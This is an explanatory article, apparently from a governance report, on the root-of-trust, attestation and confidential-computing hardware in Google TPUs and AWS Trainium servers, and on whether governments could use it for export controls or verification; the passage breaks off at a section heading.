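# Security hardware in Google TPUs, AWS Trainium and other non-Nvidia AI accelerators

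## What do a root of trust, secure boot, attestation and confidential computing do in an AI chip?

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Google designs the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium, AMD sells the Instinct line, Huawei sells the Ascend line, and smaller companies such as Cerebras and Groq make others. An accelerator normally sits in a server, where an ordinary processor, called the host, feeds it programs and data. The server belongs to an operator, often a cloud company that rents it out.

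Some accelerators also carry security hardware that checks the chip's firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip), proves the chip's identity to outsiders, or hides a customer's data from the operator. Chipmakers added it for commercial reasons. A bank that rents a machine wants to know that nobody has tampered with it, and a company that has spent heavily on training a model does not want the operator to copy the model. Policy researchers have since asked whether governments could use the same hardware for other purposes, such as enforcing export controls or checking that another state keeps to an agreement on AI.

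### Secure boot

When an accelerator powers on, the first instructions it runs come from read-only memory, which the factory fixed in the silicon and nobody can rewrite. This code and a few values that the factory burned into fuses (tiny one-time switches on the chip) form the root of trust. Every later check depends on the root of trust, and nothing on the chip checks it.

The boot code has to load the first piece of firmware from memory outside the root of trust, where an attacker may have replaced it. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's specification for an open root-of-trust design, describes how the boot code checks this firmware. The firmware file carries the manufacturer's public keys. The boot code computes a hash of them, a short, fixed-length number that changes greatly if even one bit of the input is different, and compares it with a hash in the fuses. If the hashes match, the keys are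 genuine, and the boot code uses them to check the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. It then compares the firmware's version number with a counter in the fuses and refuses any version below the counter, even one with a valid signature, because an old release may contain a security flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. The specification also calls for a signature by the chip's owner, and if the fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, firmware without the matching signature does not start.

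Engineers call this secure boot. It blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature, but it gives an outsider no evidence of what did run. A valid signature also shows only who approved the firmware, which may still be faulty.

### Measured boot

Measured boot blocks nothing. It keeps a record. Before any stage of firmware runs, the stage before it computes a hash of the new code, called a measurement, and adds this to a special register. Software cannot write to the register directly. wolfSSL's *Caliptra*, a blog post by a maker of cryptographic software, describes the single operation that the register permits, known as "extend":

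new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and the double bar means that the two values are joined end to end. The register starts at zero when the power comes on, and its value after each extension depends on all the extensions so far.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose every measurement is a three-digit number, and H writes the old register value in front of the new measurement, then takes the remainder after dividing by 997. The chip boots in three stages: a loader (measurement 412), the control firmware (305) and a scheduler (768). After the loader, the register holds 412. Appending the control firmware's measurement gives 412305, which leaves a remainder of 544. Appending the scheduler's gives 544768, which leaves 406. Now suppose an attacker alters the control firmware, changing its measurement to 911.

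| Stage | Genuine measurement | Register | Measurement after tampering | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | none | 000 | none | 000 |
| Loader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Control firmware | 305 | 544 | 911 | 153 |
| Scheduler | 768 | 406 | 768 | 230 |

The scheduler is the same in both columns, but the final value is 230 instead of 406. Running the genuine scheduler before the genuine control firmware would also change the register's final value, to 335.

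The toy example also shows why H has to be a proper cryptographic hash. The altered control firmware measures the scheduler, so it can report a false value. If it reports 944 instead of 768, the register returns to 406 and the tampering no longer shows. With division by 997, anyone can work out that number on paper. With the 384-bit hashes that Caliptra uses, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value. In either case, the altered firmware cannot prevent its own measurement, because the unaltered loader measured it before handing over control.

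A chip with only secure boot rejects unsigned firmware but cannot prove anything to a remote party. With only measured boot, the chip runs whatever its operator loads, but the operator cannot pass that firmware off as something else. Most serious designs combine the two. The difference matters for policy because a rule that requires a chip to stop depends on blocking, while a rule that requires it to report what it is running depends on measurement.

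### Attestation

An outsider cannot see inside the chip to read the register, so the chip uses attestation to report the register's value in a form the outsider can trust. To do this, the chip needs a device identity key, which is a secret unique to that chip, and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.

The verifier, the party checking the chip, sends it a fresh random number called a nonce. The chip signs the register value together with the nonce and sends back the signature, the value and its certificate. The verifier traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and checks the signature. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, because otherwise the operator could replay an old response from when the chip would still have passed. Finally, it compares the register value with reference values, a list of the hashes of approved firmware.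 In the toy example, the list contains 406, so the verifier rejects a chip that reports 230.

The verifier cannot tell from 230 alone which stage changed, so the operator's software also supplies a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the extensions using the log and checks whether they produce the signed value. The log does not need separate protection because a forged log would produce a different value.

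Chips in large data centres take firmware updates without a restart. CHIPS Alliance gives an example in which versions A and C are sound, B has a known hole, and a chip now runs C. A record of only the first and current versions would not show whether the chip ever ran B. Caliptra therefore keeps pairs of registers, one for the current state and one for the history since power-on, and the verifier checks the log of that history for B. Malicious code that got in through B could have falsified measurements in ordinary memory, but it could not have removed B's entry from the register, because software can only extend it.

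Attestation has to cover a chip's settings as well as its code. A chip with an open debug port may run genuine firmware while someone reads its registers from outside. Caliptra includes the debug state in its measurements and replaces the chip's secrets with well-known dummy values when someone unlocks debugging.

Attestation has limits that matter for governance. A measurement describes software only at the moment it loads, so if an attacker later exploits a bug in approved firmware, the register does not change. Firmware hashes also don't record what the chip has computed. For a verifier to learn that, some software has to count or log the computation. Attestation can then show that the unmodified version of this software was loaded.

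### DICE and SPDM

In the scheme so far, the identity key and the measurements are separate things, and the chip must somehow keep the key away from the very firmware on which it reports. The Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, ties the two together. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives the rule in one line:

CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

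UDS is the unique device secret, a random value that exists in only one chip. FMC is the first measured code, the firmware that runs directly after the engine. The result, the compound device identifier (CDI), is also secret, and the chip derives its keys from it. The CDI differs between chips that run the same firmware, and it changes when a chip's firmware changes. Malware that replaces the first-stage firmware therefore never gets the key that the chip used with its original firmware, and cannot sign with it. Before the engine passes control to the firmware, it must erase every trace of the UDS from memory, and a hardware mechanism must block access to the UDS.

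A legitimate security patch also changes the identifier, so it helps for the chip to have a constant identity above it. In Caliptra, the top key depends only on the device secret, and the manufacturer certifies it in the factory. That key certifies another key, which certifies the keys that depend on firmware. The verifier follows this chain and reads the measurements in the certificates.

A verifier also needs a standard way to query a device, which the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) provides. DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, which reached version 1.4 in May 2025, defines messages for authenticating a device, fetching its measurements and agreeing on session keys for private communication. The commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists for its own devices include GET_CERTIFICATE, which fetches the certificate chain; CHALLENGE, which requests proof that the device holds the key; and GET_MEASUREMENTS,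 which requests the hashes. SPDM has also become an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

The SPDM protocol only carries evidence. On Nvidia's H100, the program that answers SPDM messages runs on a small controller inside the GPU, and a manufacturer could add a similar program to many chips through an update. But the answers are only as trustworthy as the key that signs them, and if the factory never put a protected secret into the chip, the program has no trustworthy key to sign with.

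### Caliptra

Every chipmaker used to build its root of trust in its own way. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia set out to replace these separate designs with a shared one called Caliptra. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for sharing data-centre hardware designs, announced it in October 2022. Caliptra is a block of circuitry, with its firmware, that a company can copy into its own processor, accelerator or storage device. It measures what the chip boots, derives DICE keys and signs attestations.

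Anyone may use the design without paying, but control over it is narrower. The four founders make up the technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra*, a set of slides from the CHIPS Alliance, which also maintains the specification. The slides date version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.1 to September 2025. Version 1 stores and signs measurements but leaves secure boot and recovery to the rest of the chip. From version 2, a chipmaker can choose a larger form that also handles both.

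Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022) lists physical countermeasures and the integration of the block at the chip factory among the things outside Caliptra's design. Two chips with the same Caliptra block may therefore differ a good deal in how well they resist physical attacks in a laboratory. Because Caliptra is a circuit, it can't be added to a chip after manufacture.

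### Confidential computing, and where the protection sits

Confidential computing protects the customer's data while the machine is processing it, whereas boot checks and attestation deal with the software on the chip. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose contents the host's software and administrators cannot read or alter. TEEs are now familiar on ordinary server processors, where Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV let a customer run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the operator never sees.

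An accelerator complicates confidential computing because the data must leave protected memory and cross a bus, usually PCI Express (PCIe), to another chip. One solution is for the virtual machine to encrypt the data and place them in a shared buffer, from which the accelerator fetches and decrypts them. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) avoids the shared buffer. A Linux kernel patch, *PCI/TSM*, describes how TDISP lets the host assign a device to a confidential virtual machine so that the device can reach the machine's private memory. According to a white paper by AMD, the virtual machine retrieves and checks the device's identity and configuration before granting access. SPDM protects this exchange, and a separate scheme encrypts the traffic on the bus. Both the host and the accelerator must support TDISP, and the accelerator needs its own security manager to keep the customer's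 work separate from the host's software.

How much of a TEE has to be in the accelerator is a question of design. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey for the NDSS security conference of February 2026, sorted 51 designs from research and industry by the place where the controlling parts sit:

- In 16 designs, which they call Host-type, privileged software on the ordinary processor guards the path to the accelerator, and the accelerator itself often needs no change.
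- In 31 designs, the Acc.-type, the controller sits in the accelerator, on its board or in an extra device on the bus.
- In 4 designs, the Mix-type, both sides share the work. Three of these are the TDISP schemes of AMD, Arm and Intel.

Wang and colleagues recommend Host-type designs to cloud providers that buy their accelerators from others, because these providers can install and upgrade them through software patches, whereas most Acc.-type designs need new hardware. The drawback of Host-type designs is that an accelerator without a root of trust cannot prove it is genuine, and an attacker may replace it with an emulated or altered device.

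For governance, it helps to classify security features by ownership and location, which gives a slightly different division. A chip-level feature is in the accelerator and moves with it. A server-level feature is in other hardware of the same machine, such as the host processor or a security chip on the board, so it stays behind if somebody removes the accelerator and sells it. An operator-level feature is a central service run by the company that operates the machines, such as one that withholds passwords from any server that fails attestation. A government that relies on such a service is relying on the operator, however well the service may work. Some of the Acc.-type designs are server-level under this division because their security hardware is next to the accelerator, not inside it.

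Nvidia's GPUs are the standard of comparison here because Nvidia released the first commercial confidential computing on a GPU, in its Hopper generation, and outsiders have examined it closely. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the start-up of a Hopper H100. A chain of small security processors boots from signed firmware. A key stored in fuses identifies the chip. The chip derives another key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign a report of 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values from an Nvidia service. The GPU and a confidential virtual machine then agree on keys through SPDM and encrypt what they send over the bus, while a firewall hides the GPU's control registers from the host. When Gu and colleagues probed some four million register locations, 99.78 per cent returned zero.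 They also found leaks, including command metadata in plain text. Data in the GPU's own memory are unencrypted, and Nvidia does not claim that the system resists sophisticated physical attacks. The next generation, Blackwell, can also encrypt the links between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 chips and found that confidential computing reduced throughput by 1 to 3 per cent when a well-configured system ran finished models, and by 10 to 13 per cent in training. Their remark that data stay encrypted in GPU memory carries less weight than the analysis by Gu and colleagues, because they work for a company called Confidential.ai and tested speed, not security.

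### Governance functions and the no-new-silicon test

A regulator, an exporter or a treaty partner might want several things from this hardware. Proof of identity would show that a response came from a particular chip and not an imitation. Proof of location would show roughly where the chip is, so that an exporter could notice if it had left the country of sale. An operating licence would make the chip stop working unless an authorised party periodically renewed the licence. Reporting would let a developer show how much computation a training run used, or which data went into it, without handing over the model.

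Chips already in data centres will run for years, and a function that depends on a new design won't cover them. The no-new-silicon test is therefore whether the manufacturer or the operator could add the function to existing chips by changing only firmware, keys or the surrounding software. An update can add support for SPDM, more items to measure or new reference values, but it can't add a secret that has been hidden from the host since manufacture, or fixed boot code that checks a signature before anything else runs. Encryption sometimes passes the test, since some of the designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed run it as a program on the accelerator itself, without a special engine. The survey also includes SAGE, a scheme that attests a GPU by software alone, but it works only while the GPU is running and cannot establish a chain of trust from power-on.

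Where secure boot works as intended, only the company that holds the signing key can supply new firmware. A government that wants a function added to existing chips will therefore need that company to cooperate.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the best-known claim about how far existing hardware would go: "Much of the required functionality for on-chip governance is already widely deployed". It names AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia as companies whose chips have many of the needed features. It also proposes an early operating licence for exported AI chips, which would be delivered by firmware update and need no new silicon.

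CNAS qualifies this claim by adding that current AI chips have some components of its proposed architecture "but not all", and that designers of commercial versions do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimates that closing the gaps would take a leading firm between 18 months and four years. The claim is also imprecise in naming companies, because AMD and Intel sell ordinary processors as well as accelerators, and a mature TEE in a company's server processor does not show that its accelerator has one.

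Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 accelerators in the designs they surveyed had no attestation at all, and they credit only Huawei, Graphcore and Nvidia with complete mechanisms. But their sample consists of accelerators that academics had available or simulated, including old gaming cards and phone chips. Its only Google TPUs are simulations of the first and third generations, which don't show what security hardware is in the TPUs Google runs today.

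## What security hardware do Google's TPUs have, and who can check it?

Google first built TPUs for its own services, such as speech recognition and translation, and kept them in its own data centres. It designed the chips and ran and checked the machines itself, and this history shaped the security hardware. The oldest part is Titan, a separate chip on the circuit board that proves to Google's own systems that a machine is genuine. Google added a root of trust inside the TPU years later, and did not announce a TPU system that offers customers confidential computing until November 2026.

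### From the board to the chip

Google designed the first Titan chips in 2014. Google Cloud's document *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, describes a low-power microcontroller with its own processor, memory and random number generator. Google installs the chip in servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices, where it can protect an ordinary processor, a management controller or a machine-learning accelerator.

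Titan sits between the processor it protects and the flash memory that holds that processor's firmware. When the power comes on, Titan holds the processor in reset so that it cannot run any instructions. Titan's fixed boot code checks and loads Titan's own firmware, which then checks the signature on the processor's firmware. Titan releases the processor only if the signature is valid. As the processor loads more software, it can send measurements of it to Titan. Titan can therefore provide secure boot and measured boot for a chip that has neither built in.

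Each Titan chip receives its identity in a factory room with no people in it. The new chip generates a secret with its random number generator and burns it into its fuses. Another Titan chip, called the Scribe, runs the procedure but never receives the secret. The new chip derives a public key from the secret, the Scribe signs a record containing this key, and the record goes into a Google database. When a machine joins Google's production network, Google's systems look up its Titan chip's public key in that database. Google is therefore the maker of the root of trust, the operator and the verifier. An outsider who received a signed statement from a Titan chip would need Google's help to confirm that the chip was genuine.

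An attacker can also tamper with the slow bus that connects a separate security chip to the processor. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture*, last updated in September 2024, acknowledges this weakness. Titanium is Google's name for the combination of Titan, processors that encrypt storage and network traffic, motherboards without spare connectors, TEEs and the central services that issue credentials. One of its principles is to trust nothing outside the silicon package, including cables, connectors and circuit-board wiring. Google therefore lists Caliptra, the shared root-of-trust block it helped found, as a component for chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". Google names no TPU generation, so this is weak evidence about any particular one.

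The first generation that Google names is the sixth, Trillium. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google's technical brief on a service for phone users, says the company extended Titanium to TPU hardware with Trillium to meet the service's needs. It does not list the parts Google added. A diagram in the brief labels the TPU platform "Titan", which suggests that the evidence about a TPU machine comes from the Titan chip on the board. If so, the protection is at the server level and not part of the Trillium chip.

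The documentation for the seventh generation, Ironwood, is more specific. *Ironwood*, a set of slides for the Hot Chips engineering conference (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), lists an on-chip root of trust, with hardware support for secure boot and for secure testing and debugging. It also lists two features of the PCIe bus. Data Object Exchange is a mailbox for messages between a host and a device, and Component Measurement and Authentication uses such a mailbox to carry SPDM requests for certificates and measurements. With suitable firmware, a host could therefore request evidence of an Ironwood chip's identity and of what it has booted.

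These chip-level features address the weakness of the external bus. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy present them as part of confidential computing, which they call a key requirement for internal and cloud customers. But the features they list cover only identity and start-up, and the slides don't mention encryption of memory or of the links between chips. The slides also don't identify the root of trust as Caliptra or show how far Google uses the PCIe features in its data centres.

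Google announced two eighth-generation TPU chips on 22 April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, TPU 8t is for training large models and TPU 8i is for running them with little delay. Google has documented little about either chip's security hardware, and the best evidence is indirect. On 9 November 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a system that combines the 8t chip with an AMD server processor instead of Google's own Axion. According to AMD, as reported in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the AMD host checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before the TPU is allowed to access protected memory directly.

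TDISP, the protocol for assigning a device to a confidential virtual machine, follows the same order of events, though the account does not name a protocol. TechRadar also cites the trade site ServeTheHome's observation that 8tx is a new arrangement of existing chips, not a new chip design. If so, the 8t that Google announced in April already had an identity for a host to check, and Google made it a confidential computing product by changing the machine around it. The identity could instead belong to the board that carries the TPU. The details that would show whether the protection would stay with the chip if it were moved to another machine remain unpublished.

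### How Private AI Compute handles a request

The most detailed public account of TPU security in use concerns Private AI Compute, which Google launched in November 2025. The service runs Gemini models on personal data from phones, such as messages and screen contents, and Google promises that nobody but the user, not even Google, can see the data. In its launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, Google calls the protection built into the TPU infrastructure "Titanium Intelligence Enclaves".

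Google's brief and a review by the security consultancy NCC Group, which Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, wrote for Google, together show the path of a request:

1. The phone proves to a Google server that it is a genuine device and gets a token in return. Google signs the token in a blinded form, without seeing the final version, so it cannot later match the token to the phone.
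2. The phone sends its request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay hides the phone's network address from Google, and it cannot read the request, which the phone has encrypted for Google's frontend server.
3. The frontend runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. The phone's software contains a public key for it, while the matching private key stays in Keystore, a Google service that holds keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. Keystore uses the key only for a frontend that has passed attestation.
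4. The frontend passes the request over an encrypted channel to an orchestration server, also in an AMD TEE, which chooses a TPU machine.
5. The TPU machine runs the model and sends the answer back to the orchestration server.
6. Further servers in AMD TEEs check the answer against Google's policies before it returns to the phone.

Whenever two servers connect, each must prove that it runs approved software. A machine does this by producing attestation evidence that covers everything from the first changeable code to the operating system, authenticated with keys that the factory bound to Titan. A central Google service compares the evidence with internal reference values. If they match, it issues a credential, which other servers require before they connect. A TPU machine with altered firmware may still power on and run, but it should never receive a user's data.

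The phone checks that it is talking to an approved frontend but never examines the TPU. It relies on the frontend to have checked the next server, and so on along the chain, which Google calls transitive trust. A single faulty check inside Google's network could therefore admit a bad machine without any sign of it on the phone.

Google has also removed shell access from the TPU machines. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and anyone with enough privileges can normally use one to copy data out of a running machine. Google says human access to user data is impossible, even in an emergency.

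The last measure is a public ledger where Google publishes the hash of each server program before the program handles any traffic. To run a special version for a few targeted users, Google would have to either publish that version's hash or run a program missing from the ledger. Only someone who can see what the servers really run could detect an unlisted program, and that evidence stays inside Google. A hash also does not reveal what a program does, so an outsider needs the program or its source code to find out.

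### Is the TPU inside a trusted execution environment?

An AMD processor encrypts its own memory but cannot encrypt the memory attached to a TPU. Google's brief describes a separate protection for TPU workloads, a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Anderson and colleagues place the AMD enclaves in the frontend, orchestration and filtering servers. Some press reports nevertheless place the TPU within AMD's TEE. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025), for example, says both "CPU and TPU workloads" rely on it. In Google's brief, the sentence just before the description of the hardened platform can be read that way.

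AMD's TEE is a hardware barrier meant to protect data even if an attacker has taken over the host's software. Google describes different protections for its TPU platform: only attested software runs, nobody can log in, and guards control access to the building. These measures close the known routes to the data, but Google does not describe a further hardware barrier that would protect it if an attacker found a flaw in the approved software.

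The later announcement of TPU 8tx also suggests that earlier cloud TPUs lacked hardware-enforced confidential computing. AMD presents TPU 8tx as the first cloud TPU system to have it (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*), although "cloud" may refer only to machines that customers can rent and exclude Google's internal services.

The two systems are easiest to compare on encryption. In the Korean news report *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대*, 박 (2026) writes that 8tx encrypts data in the AMD processor's memory and data on its way to the TPU, but describes the protection during computation only as hardware-level.

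| Where the data are | Private AI Compute (2025) | TPU 8tx (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the AMD processors | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Path from the host to the TPU | Not documented | Encrypted |
| Memory of the TPU | Not documented | Hardware isolation; encryption not documented |
| Links between TPUs | Not documented | Not documented |

Unencrypted accelerator memory is not unusual, since Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt data in its memory either. Ironwood's memory sits in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to tap than a removable memory module.

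The links between chips are a bigger gap. An Ironwood system joins up to 9,216 chips, and according to Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, every chip can directly address all 1.77 petabytes of the system's shared memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so its data constantly travel between them, over copper within a rack and optical fibre between racks. Google's own principle is to distrust cables, and Google Cloud says some machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms", but it doesn't say whether these protect the links between TPUs. Nvidia, by comparison, documents encrypted links between GPUs for its Blackwell generation.

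### What NCC Group examined

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on a review of Private AI Compute, starting in spring 2025. They spent 21 days on the architecture as a whole, 64 on selected components, and 15 on the public summary. The component review covered the software library for the phone's encrypted session, the use of attestation and encryption between servers, the frontend's source code, the relay, the ledger, and the settings that limit crash reports and outgoing connections.

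The review covers the hardened TPU platform only in its architectural part. Its scope excluded AMD's TEE, the phone apps and the implementation of the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The published scope includes no test of a TPU, its firmware or its root of trust, so the review cannot show that the platform is comparable to a TEE in practice.

Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk findings would let an attacker exhaust the memory of a program that uses the session library. The third is a privacy risk, because an insider could work out who sent a request by comparing when a phone sets up its connection with when the request arrives. Google answered that the traffic of many simultaneous users makes such matching difficult.

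The consultants had to rely on Google for some of the evidence. They did not have permission to use the crash-reporting system, so Google showed them over a shared screen that three programs left no copy of their memory after a deliberate crash. Google's documentation says only these three programs process raw user data, which the consultants could not feasibly check. They also did only a light review of the more than 370 connections that the programs are allowed to make to other Google services, and a malicious program could ignore these limits.

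The most important part of the review concerns Borg Prime, the central service that assigns all tasks in Google's network. In Private AI Compute, Borg Prime also verifies the servers that run in TEEs. Each of these servers generates a key pair when it starts and sends Borg Prime the public key with its attestation evidence. Borg Prime checks the evidence and returns a signed token that expires. Other servers accept the token instead of checking the evidence themselves. Keystore relies on Borg Prime in the same way before decrypting a phone's messages.

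The consultants conclude that user data can leak only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allows it. Google manages all three under procedures meant to stop any single insider from compromising them. Those procedures would not stop Google as a company from having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to an altered frontend that sends a copy of every request elsewhere. Only the relay would then still protect the user, by hiding where a request came from.

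Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable. A chip has to work on unencrypted data, so its designer could build in a hidden way to leak that data. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are many orders of magnitude too slow for an AI service. The consultants knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out, and rated the protection against malicious insiders as strong.

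Their argument is convincing for the hardware but less so for Borg Prime. To hide a channel in a TPU, Google would have to plan it before manufacture and keep it secret from everyone who worked on or tested the design. To issue a fraudulent token, Google would only have to change some software. A verifier outside Google could block fraudulent tokens, but a hidden channel in the hardware would still be possible.

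### What has come of the promised outside inspection

At the time of the review, auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to check anything. Anderson and colleagues wrote that, in effect, "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google," could tell whether somebody had compromised the service. They also found that the procedure for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the keys behind Google's endorsements of its programs were the right ones.

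In its brief, Google promised that future releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phone and server and confirm that it contained only programs Google had endorsed for this purpose. Google gave no date, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company has yet received this access.

On 23 September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced a persistent memory layer for Private AI Compute that works across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a plan. The 2025 design discarded a user's data at the end of each session, so an attacker who broke in later would find nothing from earlier sessions. Stored memories don't have that protection and depend on continuing control of the keys, which makes independent inspection more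 valuable than it was at launch.

Apple's private AI service shows that outside inspection is possible on Google's machines. In June 2026 Apple extended the service, Private Cloud Compute, to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the programs for inspection and to give researchers access to live machines. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in its fleet. For components that could leak user data, the evidence must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections that summer.

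This service runs on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors, with Titan. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, does not mention TPUs, and neither company explains the choice of hardware. The rule about independent vendors may be one reason for it. An Nvidia GPU in a Google server signs with a key that Nvidia vouches for, whereas Google makes both the TPU and Titan. Pairing a TPU with an AMD or Intel processor adds a second vendor for the host, but not for the accelerator.

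### What a customer who rents TPUs can verify

Google's cloud customers can already check a lot if they rent Nvidia GPUs. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes confidential machines with an AMD processor and an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, and one early customer cites signed attestation from both chips as a reason for using them. A version with a single GPU has been generally available since 7 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *release notes*. For Confidential Space, a Google product that lets several organisations compute on pooled data, customers can have an Intel service check the attestation, instead of Google, before anyone releases keys to the workload.

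TPUs had nothing comparable before 8tx. TechRadar found that in mid-November 2026 Google's documentation still said customers cannot attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. A company that rents an ordinary Ironwood or 8t system therefore has no documented way to obtain a signed statement from the TPU, even though Ironwood has a root of trust. The company relies on Google's control plane, the central software that manages the fleet. The control plane admits a server to production only if its attestation matches the expected hardware and software, but the company cannot see the result of this check.

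TPU 8tx should change this, and Google claims its protections cause almost no loss of performance. If the TPU signs its own measurements and Google publishes the matching reference values, customers can check the accelerator directly. If customers receive only AMD's statement about the host, they can verify that a genuine AMD processor is running certain software, but they have to trust that software to have checked the TPU properly. According to TechRadar, neither company has published the key security details.

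Google has not explained why it chose AMD over Axion either. TechRadar points out that Google's list of supported confidential machines includes only AMD and Intel systems, and suggests that Google would have had to qualify an equivalent on Axion from scratch. As a side effect, the choice puts another company's root of trust in a TPU server.

### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google has begun to let customers install TPUs in their own buildings. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, calls this the most recent use of TPUs and puts the total number of TPU customers, wherever their machines are, at nearly 100. Selected customers will be able to install 8tx themselves, and Oracle has said that it will offer TPUs in its cloud. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) even judges the two newest systems better suited to private data centres than to the cloud. (Its description of them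 as containing x86 cores is misleading for 8tx, because the AMD processors sit in sockets of their own.)

Several protections that Google describes for its own fleet depend on its control of the building. For example, Google lists physical security among the defences of user data in Private AI Compute. At a customer's site, the customer's staff control access to the room and can work on a machine for weeks without a Google employee noticing. They can also reach the cables between TPUs, so the lack of documentation on link encryption matters more there than in Google's own data centres.

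Google also has not documented whether a TPU at a customer's site must still report to Google's central services. In its own data centres, Google can shut out a machine that fails attestation because the control plane gives it no work and no credentials. If a TPU at a customer's site must also report to Google, then Google keeps that power over hardware it has sold. Otherwise, somebody else has to check Titan's measurements, and they need Google's reference values and a way to recognise genuine chips.

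A model developer that places its weights on TPUs in someone else's building wants protection from the building's owner. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that 8tx lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data even there, according to TechRadar. The owner may want evidence that Google cannot access the machines remotely. Attestation can meet both needs, but only if each party can check it without relying on the other. A regulator inspecting the same machines would also need to check it independently.

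## Is AWS Trainium protected by its own hardware or by the server around it?

Trainium's documented protection is at the server level. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out Trainium chips through EC2, its service for renting computers. Each rented machine, called an instance, is either a whole server or a virtual machine that occupies part of one. The protection comes from the Nitro System, a set of cards, chips and software that surrounds the host processor in every modern EC2 server. AWS's documents on Nitro and on attestation describe no root of trust inside the Trainium chip.

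### How a Nitro server starts

The main board of a Nitro server holds the host processors, which run the customer's work. One or more Nitro Cards handle networking, storage and management. Each card is a small computer with its own processor and firmware, physically separate from the main board but connected to it by PCIe. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium, also designs these cards.

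According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the server's primary card, the Nitro Controller, starts first. Its processor runs fixed code from read-only memory, which measures and verifies the first firmware in the card's flash memory, beginning a chain of checks. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip with measurement registers, holds keys that the Controller needs for the later stages. If nothing has changed, those keys unlock further data and the boot continues. Otherwise, the data stay encrypted and the server goes out of service before it can host a customer. AWS has also applied formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking code, to the fixed boot code, because a mistake there would be built into the silicon.

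Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip on the main board uses the host processors' reset pins to keep them from running, much as Titan does in Google's servers. The Controller verifies the firmware that starts the main board, the firmware of the board's remote-management processor and "all other system firmware", and only then instructs the Security Chip to release the processors. Whoever commands the Controller can therefore keep the whole server from starting, which matters for operating licences.

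The Security Chip keeps working after start-up, intercepting every attempt to write to the board's firmware memory. This is most useful when a customer rents a whole server with no AWS software on the host processor, because they could otherwise alter the firmware and leave the changes in place for the next customer.

Most customers rent a virtual machine instead, and the Nitro Hypervisor divides the server among them. AWS included only what the hypervisor needs, so it has no networking software, general-purpose file system or shell. The Controller loads a known-good copy of the hypervisor at start-up. The hypervisor also assigns accelerators to virtual machines, whether AWS or another company made the chips.

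AWS says much less about the accelerator's own firmware. The Controller manages the firmware that goes onto the server's other components, which could include Trainium. But AWS does not name accelerators in its account of the boot checks, or explain how a Trainium chip loads its firmware or whether the Security Chip can hold the chip in reset. If the Controller checks Trainium's firmware, the chip can start safely in an AWS server without its own root of trust, but it would lose that protection in any server without a Nitro Controller.

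### What the Isolation Engine's proof covers

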